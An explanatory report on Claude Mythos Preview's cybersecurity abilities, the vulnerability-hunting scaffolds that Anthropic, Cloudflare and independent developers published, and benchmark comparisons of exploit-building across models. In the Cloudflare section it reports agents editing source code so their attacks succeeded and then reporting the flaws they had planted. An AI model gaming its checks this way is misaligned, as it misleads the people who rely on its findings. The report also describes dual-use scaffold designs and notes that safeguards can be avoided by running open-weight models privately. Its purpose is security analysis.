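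Anthropic also withheld most of its evidence in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported thousands of serious flaws, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by then, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. Its deadline was 135 days after the report.

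In the meantime, Anthropic published hashes of some of its documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but when Anthropic releases the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash doesn't prove what a file contains, or that it contains anything.

Outside experts whom Anthropic had hired reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic had already screened these reports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, readers can't tell whether the published examples are typical.

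### The case for a head start

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders what *Claude Project Glasswing* calls a "head start". Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. If anyone could buy access, attackers could exploit flaws in the software most people depend on before maintainers had fixed them.

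Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The danger is greatest during the transition, while old flaws remain and the ability to find them is new.

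The head start would also be short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, predicts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, Glasswing's first members would have a head start of 8 to 14 months from the April announcement.

Patching flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* reports that by 22 May the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for only 97, or about 6%. A head start over attackers does little to help maintainers who haven't had time to use it. But releasing the model sooner would have given attackers the same ability while even more of the flaws were unpatched, so the backlog doesn't show that Anthropic should have done so.

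The choice of members also left gaps. Schneier on Security considers it sensible to start with the largest software makers, but points out that industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software may be harder for a language model to check, because these models do best on software similar to their training data. The June expansion added some of these industries.

The developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026), but others thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger as marketing. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the main disagreement is about whether Mythos Preview was much better than existing models. If older models could do largely the same things, the argument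 for restricting this one would fail.

### The scaffold Anthropic described

Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold built on Claude Code, which anyone can install. It works as follows:

1. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection.
2. They ask Claude to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file of fixed constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet might get a 5.
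3. They start many copies of Claude Code with Mythos Preview, each focused on a different file, beginning with the highest ratings. The prompt is a paragraph that essentially asks the model to find a security flaw.
4. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to check. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input or program that demonstrates it.
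5. Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

As with AlphaEvolve, automatic checking makes this kind of search much easier. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors as the program runs, so researchers can tell whether an error reported by a model is real. Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for flaws in the Firefox browser, and all 112 that it sent to Firefox's developers were genuine.

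One search covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against treating this as the cost of finding the flaw, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

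Anthropic describes Mythos as a general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train it to find and exploit flaws, and that these skills emerged as it got better at coding, reasoning and working independently. Some descriptions of the ports suggest instead that it was specially trained. *Running your own Claude Mythos*, by GuardingPearSoftware, calls it a security system designed to discover and exploit flaws. Because the skills emerged from general improvements, a port of this scaffold could, like Open Deep Research, improve with each new public model. Any laboratory that builds a strong enough coding model may also get the hacking ability, which limits how long one company's restriction can matter.

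### Cloudflare's eight stages

Cloudflare, whose network protects millions of internet applications, is a Glasswing member and tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. It published its scaffold's design on 18 May. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company first pointed an ordinary coding agent at a repository. In a project of 100,000 lines, one session could usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of the places where an attack might start before the model's working memory filled up. The model could then lose track of earlier findings.

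Cloudflare therefore divided the search into many small jobs:

| Stage | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Agents map the code and the places where outside data enters, then write the first list of tasks | Gives later agents the same background |
| Hunt | About 50 agents at a time each look for one kind of attack in one area, and can run test programs | Covers more code than one agent could |
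| Validate | A separate agent tries to disprove each finding | Removes false alarms |
| Gapfill | The scaffold sends thinly covered areas back for another search | Stops agents from repeating the attacks they have already found |
| Dedupe | The scaffold merges findings with the same cause | Keeps one flaw from filling the queue |
| Trace | Agents check whether outside data can reach the flaw | Separates flaws in principle from flaws an attacker can use |
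| Feedback | Each reachable flaw creates new search tasks in the software it affects | Finds related problems |
| Report | An agent writes up the result in a fixed format | Makes findings easy to search and sort |

Suppose a shared library for reading images relies on a length given in the image file. A hunter might notice this and write a small program that makes the library crash. The validator would look for a reason the finding is wrong, such as a length check elsewhere in the code. If it found none, the tracer would check each service that uses the library. The flaw is urgent in a service that accepts pictures from strangers, but may be harmless in one that reads only the company's own logo.

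Cloudflare judged tracing to be the most important stage. It also found that assigning a second agent to disagree with the first reduced false alarms much more than telling one agent to be careful.

This design is consistent with Anthropic's scaffold, which gives the model little direction, because both companies tell each agent where to look. Anthropic advises against telling the agent how to search that area, and later reported that long checklists make discovery worse because the model finds fewer new kinds of flaw.

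In June Cloudflare also published *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), which included a slightly tidied version of the roughly 450 lines of instructions from which it had developed its scaffold. The company called the prompts the real source of value and hoped to release the whole scaffold later. A single run of the original instructions found only about half of the flaws that several runs found, and these tended to be the simpler ones.

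The June post also shows why validation takes up so much of the work. Agents sometimes edited the source code to make their own attack succeed, then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare then required every confirmed finding to include a test that runs on the unmodified code. Of 20,799 suspected flaws, about 12,057 passed validation, and the company later discarded many of those as duplicates.

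### Mythos Research Edition and its missing phase

Keyvan Hardani, an AI researcher and engineer, built a port called Mythos Research Edition without waiting for Cloudflare's design. It was available by 24 April, when GuardingPearSoftware tried it. The port follows the outline of Anthropic's scaffold and runs on public Claude models through Claude Code. Hardani divided the work into seven phases and published six of them.

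The published phases first identify the programming language and search the code for sinks, operations that can be dangerous if an attacker controls their input. One example is a database command built from text that a user typed. The port ranks files by the sinks they contain and starts an agent for each of the highest-ranked files. A second agent then reviews every finding and confirms it, downgrades it, rejects it or asks for more information. The last phase combines the results into a report.

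Anthropic asks the model to judge each file. Ranking files with a fixed list of patterns instead takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it can miss a flaw that involves no obviously dangerous operation. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, for instance, depended on how the program compared numbers that were extremely far apart, so a list of risky commands would probably have missed it. Cloudflare connected Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns, to its own scaffold, but its agents never used it in a month.

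Hardani held back the sixth phase (numbered 5, because his count starts at 0), which runs attacks to check that they work. GuardingPearSoftware explains that he left it out so that the port would not become an automated exploitation system. He withheld something more substantial than Connor Leahy did with his unpublished copy of GPT-2, whose weights turned out to be poor, because the missing phase turns a suspected flaw into a working attack.

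Building a demonstration of a bug and running it on a test system is one of the best ways to avoid false alarms. Anthropic's advice to security teams describes one group that counts a finding as real only if the agent can do this. The group called such testing the most effective improvement it had made. A defender who uses Hardani's port has to rely on a second model's opinion or do the testing by hand.

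Omitting the phase does little to stop a skilled attacker. In GuardingPearSoftware's log, the program looks for a missing file when it reaches this phase, prints a warning and continues, so anyone can see where a replacement belongs. Writing one that works reliably is harder, though a coding agent could help. The omission probably most hinders people who would run a complete tool but couldn't write the missing phase themselves.

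GuardingPearSoftware's test was too small to show how well the port finds flaws. The target was a small astronaut game, in which the program found 76 sinks and selected eight files. The agents finished in about a minute and a half. The only published finding is a low-severity one, that the game records too much information in its log. GuardingPearSoftware rates such systems "strong" at finding some kinds of flaw and "limited" at building full attacks, but gives no measurements to support these ratings. Measuring the port's success rate would require running it repeatedly on programs with known flaws and counting the hits, misses and false alarms.

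The costs are also easy to compare badly. The test allowed each of eight agents to spend up to $3, or $24 in total, while Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost nearly $20,000. The port seems more than 800 times cheaper, but most of this difference comes from the size of the search:

| | Eight-file test of the port | Anthropic's OpenBSD search |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 8 | About 1,000 |
| Total for the search | At most $24 | Under $20,000 |
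| Per run | At most $3 | Under $20 on average |
| Cost of 1,000 runs | At most $3,000 | Under $20,000 |

For the same number of runs, the cost gap shrinks to about sevenfold, excluding the cost of reviewing the findings. This comparison still unfairly favours the port, because an agent that stops at $3 may miss a difficult flaw. The cost per confirmed flaw in the same program would be a more useful measure.

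### A copy of Cloudflare's design on the same day

A developer known as evilsocket copied Cloudflare's scaffold much faster. The repository dates from 18 May, the day Cloudflare published its post. *audit* (evilsocket, 2026) credits Cloudflare with the design and describes the project as a from-scratch reimplementation.

Cloudflare had described the eight stages and the reason for each, but had not yet released any prompts or code. evilsocket supplied a prompt for every stage, formal rules for the format of each answer, a database to track the work and the program that runs it all. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.7 did the mapping, validation and tracing, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the rest. Findings were therefore checked by a different model from the one that made them, as Cloudflare recommended.

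The port runs on an ordinary Claude subscription. A large project can produce 15 to 50 search tasks and more than 25 findings to check, so evilsocket included settings to run one agent at a time and to stop at a chosen spending limit, such as $30. Cloudflare typically ran about 50 hunters at once.

The port also lacks some of the tracing features that were so useful to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's tracer uses an index of the company's code to follow a flaw from a shared library into every repository that uses the library. The published port takes one repository at a time, and its documentation mentions no such index. A small project may never need one, but a company with hundreds of connected programs would have to build its own.

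Within five days, evilsocket had added support for other companies' models, including the open-weight Qwen3-Coder. This weakens Anthropic's control over ports that use Claude. The public Claude models have safeguards against dangerous security work, which Anthropic left out of the version of Mythos Preview it gave to Glasswing members. As with OpenEvolve, a user can avoid these safeguards altogether by running an open-weight model on a private machine.

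Another addition lets the agents test findings against a running website or service, using login details that the user provides, and drop any they can't reproduce. This gives users a close equivalent of the phase that Hardani had withheld. It makes the tool more useful to a company checking its own service, but the program has no obvious way to check whether the user owns the target. evilsocket instructs the agents to contact only the chosen service and the user's computer. The port does not isolate the agents from the rest of that computer, so evilsocket advises running it in a disposable virtual machine when the code under test is untrusted.

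By 23 May the project had 443 stars on GitHub, but its documentation gives no test scores or list of flaws found. Still, evilsocket had shown that one developer could turn a public description of a complex scaffold into a program within hours. It is unknown how well the program matches Cloudflare's, especially since evilsocket had to write new prompts and Cloudflare considers its own very important.

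Other developers made similar tools. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes using an open coding agent to run a workflow much like Anthropic's. ndurner (2026) notes that Visa later released a scaffold based on what it learned from Project Glasswing.

### Anthropic's own open scaffold

Anthropic published its own scaffold in late May, four days after evilsocket's. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) presents it as a reference for finding and fixing flaws with Claude, based on work with security teams since the launch of Mythos Preview. The company intended it as a starting point for teams to adapt to their own code. Anthropic does not maintain the project, and offers a paid product, Claude Security, to customers who want a finished service.

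The scaffold first compiles the target program with AddressSanitizer, then has an agent divide the code into areas to search. Several agents work in parallel, and each must find an input that crashes the program three times out of three. A separate agent repeats the crash in a fresh container. It receives only the crashing input, so the explanation from the agent that found the crash can't influence it. Other agents remove duplicates and write a report on how serious each flaw is and how an attacker might use it.

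Another command writes patches. The new code must compile, handle the input that caused the crash without crashing again, and pass the program's existing tests. A fresh agent then tries to get around the fix. Anthropic warns that even a patch that passes may not suit the project's maintainers, and that many of its partners still find sorting and patching bugs the slowest parts of the work.

Anthropic was stricter about isolation than evilsocket. The automatic part of its scaffold won't start outside a secure container unless the user overrides the check, and inside the container the agents can contact only the Claude service. This mainly protects users, because the scaffold runs unfamiliar code that could damage their machines.

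The published scaffolds differ most in what they count as proof:

| Scaffold | What its developer published | How it checks a suspected flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Description | Runs the program, then a second agent reviews the report |
| Mythos Research Edition | Code without the phase that runs attacks | A second agent reviews the finding, but nothing runs an attack |
| Cloudflare | Description in May, starting instructions in June | Runs test programs, then checks that an attacker could reach the flaw |
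| audit | Code | Follows Cloudflare, with optional tests against a live service |
| Anthropic, May | Code | Requires a crash that a second agent can repeat |

A repeatable crash is a useful compromise. It is strong evidence of a memory error and lets the maintainer test a patch, but an attacker would usually need to do much more work to turn it into control of the machine. This approach doesn't suit flaws that may never cause a crash, such as a website showing one customer another customer's bills.

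### Where Anthropic may have seen the danger

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a scaffold for the same kind of work, which suggests it thought most of the danger lay in the model. It had already reported that its publicly released Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws at scale but almost never managed to write an exploit on its own. A scaffold for finding flaws would therefore give attackers fairly little they lacked, and would help defenders without access to Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues urged such defenders to start building scaffolds with public models.

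Cloudflare's experience is consistent with this view. It ran other models in the same scaffold, and they found a fair number of the same flaws but generally failed to combine them into a working attack.

However, Anthropic treated some scaffolds as riskier than others. Carlini and colleagues mention that researchers had built scaffolds with which Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits without human help, but the April post does not include them. In June, Anthropic also offered the tools it had developed for Glasswing members, but only to trusted security teams that asked for them. The scaffold it published has no stage for building a full exploit. Anthropic seems to have distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them, much as Hardani did.

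Anthropic may have had other reasons for these choices. The tools for members may have needed support that Anthropic could give to only a few teams, or the company may have wanted to keep them for its paid product. An open scaffold that uses Claude by default also brings in customers. By late May the ports by Hardani and evilsocket were already public, so one more scaffold for finding flaws added little risk. Anthropic's choices fit the view that the model was the main danger, but they don't prove that the company held that view.

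### OpenMythos

In *OpenMythos*, Kye Gomez tried to reconstruct Claude Mythos Preview's architecture, whereas the two ports, by Hardani and evilsocket, rebuilt scaffolds and used existing models. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) covered the project on 20 April, less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

Most language models are transformers, which pass text once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Gomez suspects that Mythos is a recurrent-depth transformer, which uses some of its layers repeatedly. In this design, a few ordinary layers first turn the text into numbers. A middle block then processes those numbers several times with the same weights, and a few final layers use the result to predict the next token.

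If the middle block runs 16 times, the model does the work of 16 blocks but stores the weights of only one. This saves memory but not computing time. It could also let a model think longer about a hard problem by running the block more often. *OpenMythos* gives the rule for each repetition as

hₜ₊₁ = A·hₜ + B·e + Transformer(hₜ, e)

hₜ is the model's internal state after t repetitions, and e is the text as encoded by the first layers. A and B are learned numbers that control how much of the old state and the original text to carry forward. The last term is the middle block's output. Adding e at each repetition keeps the model from drifting away from the question.

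If A is too large, the state keeps growing and the model becomes impossible to train. In a simplified case without the last term, where B·e equals 1 and the state starts at 0, an A of 0.5 takes the state to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and it settles near 2. If A is 2, the state goes to 1, 3, 7 and 15, and keeps growing. Gomez used a formula from published research that always keeps A between 0 and 1.

A blogger tested this on a home computer and described the results in *Architecture Verified Mythology Intact*. The smallest version, with about 1.06 billion randomly set weights, ran correctly. When the blogger forced A to equal 2, the size of the internal state rose from 92 to more than 23,000 over eight repetitions. With Gomez's starting value of about 0.37, it settled at 144. The model's top choice for the next token after one repetition matched its choice after 16 repetitions only 35% of the time.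 After 12 repetitions, it matched 96% of the time.

The blogger also found an undocumented limit on the number of repetitions. The code stores a separate small adjustment for each repetition in a table of fixed length. A model set up for 16 repetitions fails on the 17th, so users can't extend its reasoning by adding repetitions beyond the number its designer planned.

These tests show that Gomez built a working recurrent-depth transformer, but they provide no evidence that Anthropic did. Anthropic has not published the architecture, and Gomez infers it from what Mythos can do. For example, he notes that research has found looped models good at combining facts in new ways, and that Mythos seems good at this too. But a conventional model might acquire the same ability through more training or better data. He also cites a post on X by Sigrid Jin, who made claw-code, but Jin's theory about Mythos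 was also speculation. Even a correct guess about the general type of architecture would not reveal the model's size or most of the details that matter in training.

More importantly for security, the project provides no trained weights, so a new copy of the model produces meaningless text. Putting it inside Hardani's or evilsocket's scaffold would not produce any useful bug reports.

Gomez includes a training program for a version with 3 billion weights, which by default learns from a collection of educational web pages. Someone with enough computing power could use it to make a small language model, but there is no reason to expect that model to have expert hacking ability. The largest design has a trillion weights, which would take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Training it would require the data, hardware and expertise of a major laboratory. An attacker who wanted a model without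 supervision would do far better to download an already trained open-weight model.

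## How far public models match Mythos Preview

How closely public models match Claude Mythos Preview depends on the task. Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, and turning it into a working exploit usually takes far more skill. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, small public models could recognise some of the flaws the company had publicised, and stronger ones could find some of them in full source files. Open-weight models remained far behind at building exploits until August, when the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

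### Recognising a flaw in an excerpt

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, challenged Anthropic's account within two days of the announcement. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap models the code behind two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an outsider take over a machine sharing files on a network. The faulty function builds a message in a 128-byte space. It fills 32 bytes itself, then copies up to 400 bytes of network data into the remaining 96, so up to 304 bytes can spill into other memory.

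Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models recognised this flaw in a single reply, without running any code. The smallest was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion of its weights for each token and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the same models. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger relative of the smallest model, explained it fully, and the open-weight Kimi K2 explained most of it. Qwen3 32B rated the OpenBSD code as secure, although it had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical. Fort describes AI's ability in security as "jagged", because a model that does well on one task may fail a similar one.

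A model that reports a flaw in everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test, so it matters how often these models raise false alarms. Fort tested more than 25 models on a short program that seems to put a user's text into a database command, a common and serious flaw. The program puts the user's text second in a list of three items, deletes the first item, and then uses the second of the two that remain, which is always the same harmless word. GPT-OSS-20b traced this correctly, while many larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. However, Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 passed it. One short test is also weak evidence that small models generally raise fewer false alarms.

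A reader named Chase Brower then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the experiment with more models, six of which completed three runs on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions.

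Suppose 10 of a project's 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would report 10 real flaws and 6,660 false ones. In practice, it would probably flag a smaller share of the sound functions, because most look less suspicious than one that has just had a serious flaw repaired. There could still be far too many reports to check by hand.

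Critics also objected that Fort had done the hardest part himself by isolating the right code. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to handing someone a needle with a couple of straws instead of a haystack. Fort had already acknowledged the problem, calling his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve without help. Some of his prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to look for.

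In his defence, Fort argued that a good scaffold narrows the search anyway, as Anthropic's does by ranking files. He also argued that the false alarms show why a scaffold needs to check what a model reports. Both points are reasonable, but his April tests did not include a scaffold, so they couldn't show whether one would pick out the right function for a small model or catch the model's mistakes.

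### Finding a flaw in a larger body of code

AISLE later built a scaffold called nano-analyzer to answer this objection. The open tool, described in AISLE's *System Over Model*, scans a whole codebase without anyone choosing excerpts for it. It detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a model as small as GPT-OSS-20b. AISLE also reported new FreeBSD bugs that the project's maintainers had confirmed. These are better evidence than the old flaw, because AISLE already knew about that flaw and could have adjusted the tool until it succeeded.

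In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three newly listed FreeBSD flaws credited to AISLE and three credited to Anthropic in the same release cycle. He acknowledges that either company may have found others not yet public. AISLE has used models from several developers, including Anthropic's, so the tally compares the two companies' results more than it compares small models with Mythos Preview.

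Vidoc Security, which sells tools for finding flaws, tested two stronger public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It chose flaws that Anthropic had publicised and that maintainers had since fixed, and gave each model the file containing the flaw. The model first divided the file into sections. A separate agent then examined each section, with permission to read other files in the project. Vidoc ran each model three times on each target:

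| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (encryption library) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD (operating system) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial results only | Partial results only |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial results only | Partial results only |

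Each file cost less than $30 to scan. The Botan result is notable because the flaw had nothing to do with memory. Botan accepted a digital certificate as trusted if its name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one, without checking that the two were the same.

In one wolfSSL run, the model came close to the flaw but misidentified it. It noticed that the program failed to check the length of a hash. The actual flaw was that the program didn't check whether the type of hash suited the key, which has different and more serious consequences. A maintainer who followed the model's advice might have fixed the wrong problem.

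Three runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finds a flaw half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of finding it in all three runs.

Vidoc removed most of the search by choosing which file the agents would check. At up to $30 per file, checking a project of 1,000 files in the same way could cost $30,000, more than Anthropic spent on its whole OpenBSD search. One prompt also told an agent to focus on 58 particular lines of the FreeBSD file. This could look like a hint, but Vidoc explains that the model had chosen those lines itself while planning the search, and that they were one of 42 sections.

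Vidoc also knew what a correct answer looked like. Someone searching unfamiliar code would have to investigate the reports from all 42 sections, and Vidoc did not publish a count of false alarms. Vidoc concluded that public models can do much of the finding, but that checking their reports and deciding which ones matter remains difficult.

A fair comparison of Mythos Preview with earlier models at this task would give each the same scaffold and budget, and a project whose flaws nobody had publicised. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI found no public benchmark that did this well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) instead looked at flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase may not be due to the model alone, because Project Glasswing's members also had Anthropic's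 usage credits to spend. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as many searches.

The curl project, which makes widely used software for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI tools on its code before it tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl may have had few flaws left because so many people and programs had already examined it, so the result doesn't show what Mythos Preview would find in more ordinary software.

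Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Scores on CyberGym, a widely quoted benchmark, don't settle the question either. CyberGym gives a model a description of a flaw in a program and asks it to make the program crash, which a model can do without being able to find the flaw. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which describes the benchmark as a test of finding known flaws, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as a successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already near the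 highest score the benchmark allows.

### Building a working exploit

Public models were much further behind at writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In 29 more cases, Mythos Preview took an important step towards an exploit by gaining control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on.

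Anthropic designed and ran the Firefox comparison, but two benchmarks led by university researchers gave similar results. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then works towards 16 goals of increasing difficulty. Early goals include triggering the flaw, and later ones include reading protected memory and escaping V8's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from a flaw. The final goal is to run any code the attacker chooses. A program checks whether the model has reached each goal.

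*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mythos Preview carried out with the benchmark's developers. In six attempts at each of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview reached the final goal at least once for 21 of them. No other model reached it for any flaw with the standard scaffold. One model on the public scoreboard reached it for two flaws, using its developer's private scaffold. All the models could trigger the flaws, so Mythos Preview did better only in the later steps.

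An exploit often fails if any one step fails, which helps explain how the gap between models can become so wide. If an exploit has four steps, a model that completes each step half the time will complete all four in about 6% of attempts (0.5⁴). A model that completes each step 90% of the time will complete all four in about 66%. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

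The second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 (about 17%) in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (about 2%). Epoch AI, citing the benchmark's developers, notes that perhaps a third of the flaws can't lead to a full exploit. ExploitGym switches off some standard defences, which makes it easier than a real attack in that respect.

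These results fit Cloudflare's finding that other models could spot many of the same bugs but generally couldn't chain them into one attack.

Fort's tests of small models stopped well short of this. He asked them how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw when the obvious attack was too large for the available space. Several suggested plausible ways around the problem, but none proposed Mythos Preview's solution of splitting the attack across 15 requests. Nobody tested the suggested attacks. Fort argued that the gap matters less for defenders, who mostly need to find and repair flaws. This is partly true, but Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could check its findings by building exploits.

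Epoch AI also combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had cited as its equal, was about three months ahead. The two models had seemed equal mainly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while others used benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

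### GLM-5.3

Open-weight models still couldn't build full browser exploits in July. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached ExploitBench's final goal on none of the 41 flaws. The best models reached it on an average of 20.

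Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about a month later, in mid-August. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench and published the results on 29 September. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56:

| Model | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 | 12.2% |
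| Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 | 13.7% |

The gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.129 × 0.871 × 2/410) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

where 0.129 is the success rate of the two models combined. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not fully independent, so this is only a rough guide.

A rate of 13.7% is consistent with Mythos Preview's exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, because the 21 includes every flaw that it exploited at least once in six tries. If Mythos Preview had a 13.7% chance on each try at every flaw, it would exploit about 24 of the 41 at least once. Some flaws are harder than others, which lowers the expected number to somewhere around 21.

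Anthropic also used its own private benchmark, in which a model must take control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's figure came from 100 randomly selected tasks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). With so few successes, the difference between the two models is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. The contrast with older models is more informative, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 succeeded on any of those tasks.

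The remaining tests were closer to real attacks. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and chained them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In the spring, Cloudflare had generally not seen other models do this kind of chaining. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, built an exploit from two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. But these were individual successes with expert help, so they don't show how often a less skilled person would get the same result.

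Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 was well behind newer American models. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. UK AISI and CAISI had measured 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. These scores include credit for intermediate goals, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing any exploits. They aren't directly comparable with the success rates in Anthropic's test.

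Security training probably explains part of the rapid improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. Anthropic, by contrast, described Mythos Preview's hacking skills as a by-product of general improvement.

Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If the researchers are right, restricting Mythos Preview may also have protected Anthropic's head start by keeping the model's output from rivals who wanted to copy it.

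Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can also get around its safeguards, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology noted when it assessed GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026).

### The length of the head start

After announcing GLM-5.3, Z.ai held back the model's weights for further safety testing. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights' release to 25 August, three days before the deadline Z.ai had set. That was 20 weeks after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the first members of Project Glasswing, and 12 weeks after it gave access to the members that joined in June.

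In May, Cheng and colleagues reported Anthropic's forecast that models comparable to Mythos Preview would arrive in 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3's weights were public three months later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such models "have now arrived". They credit Project Glasswing's members with finding more than 10,000 flaws.

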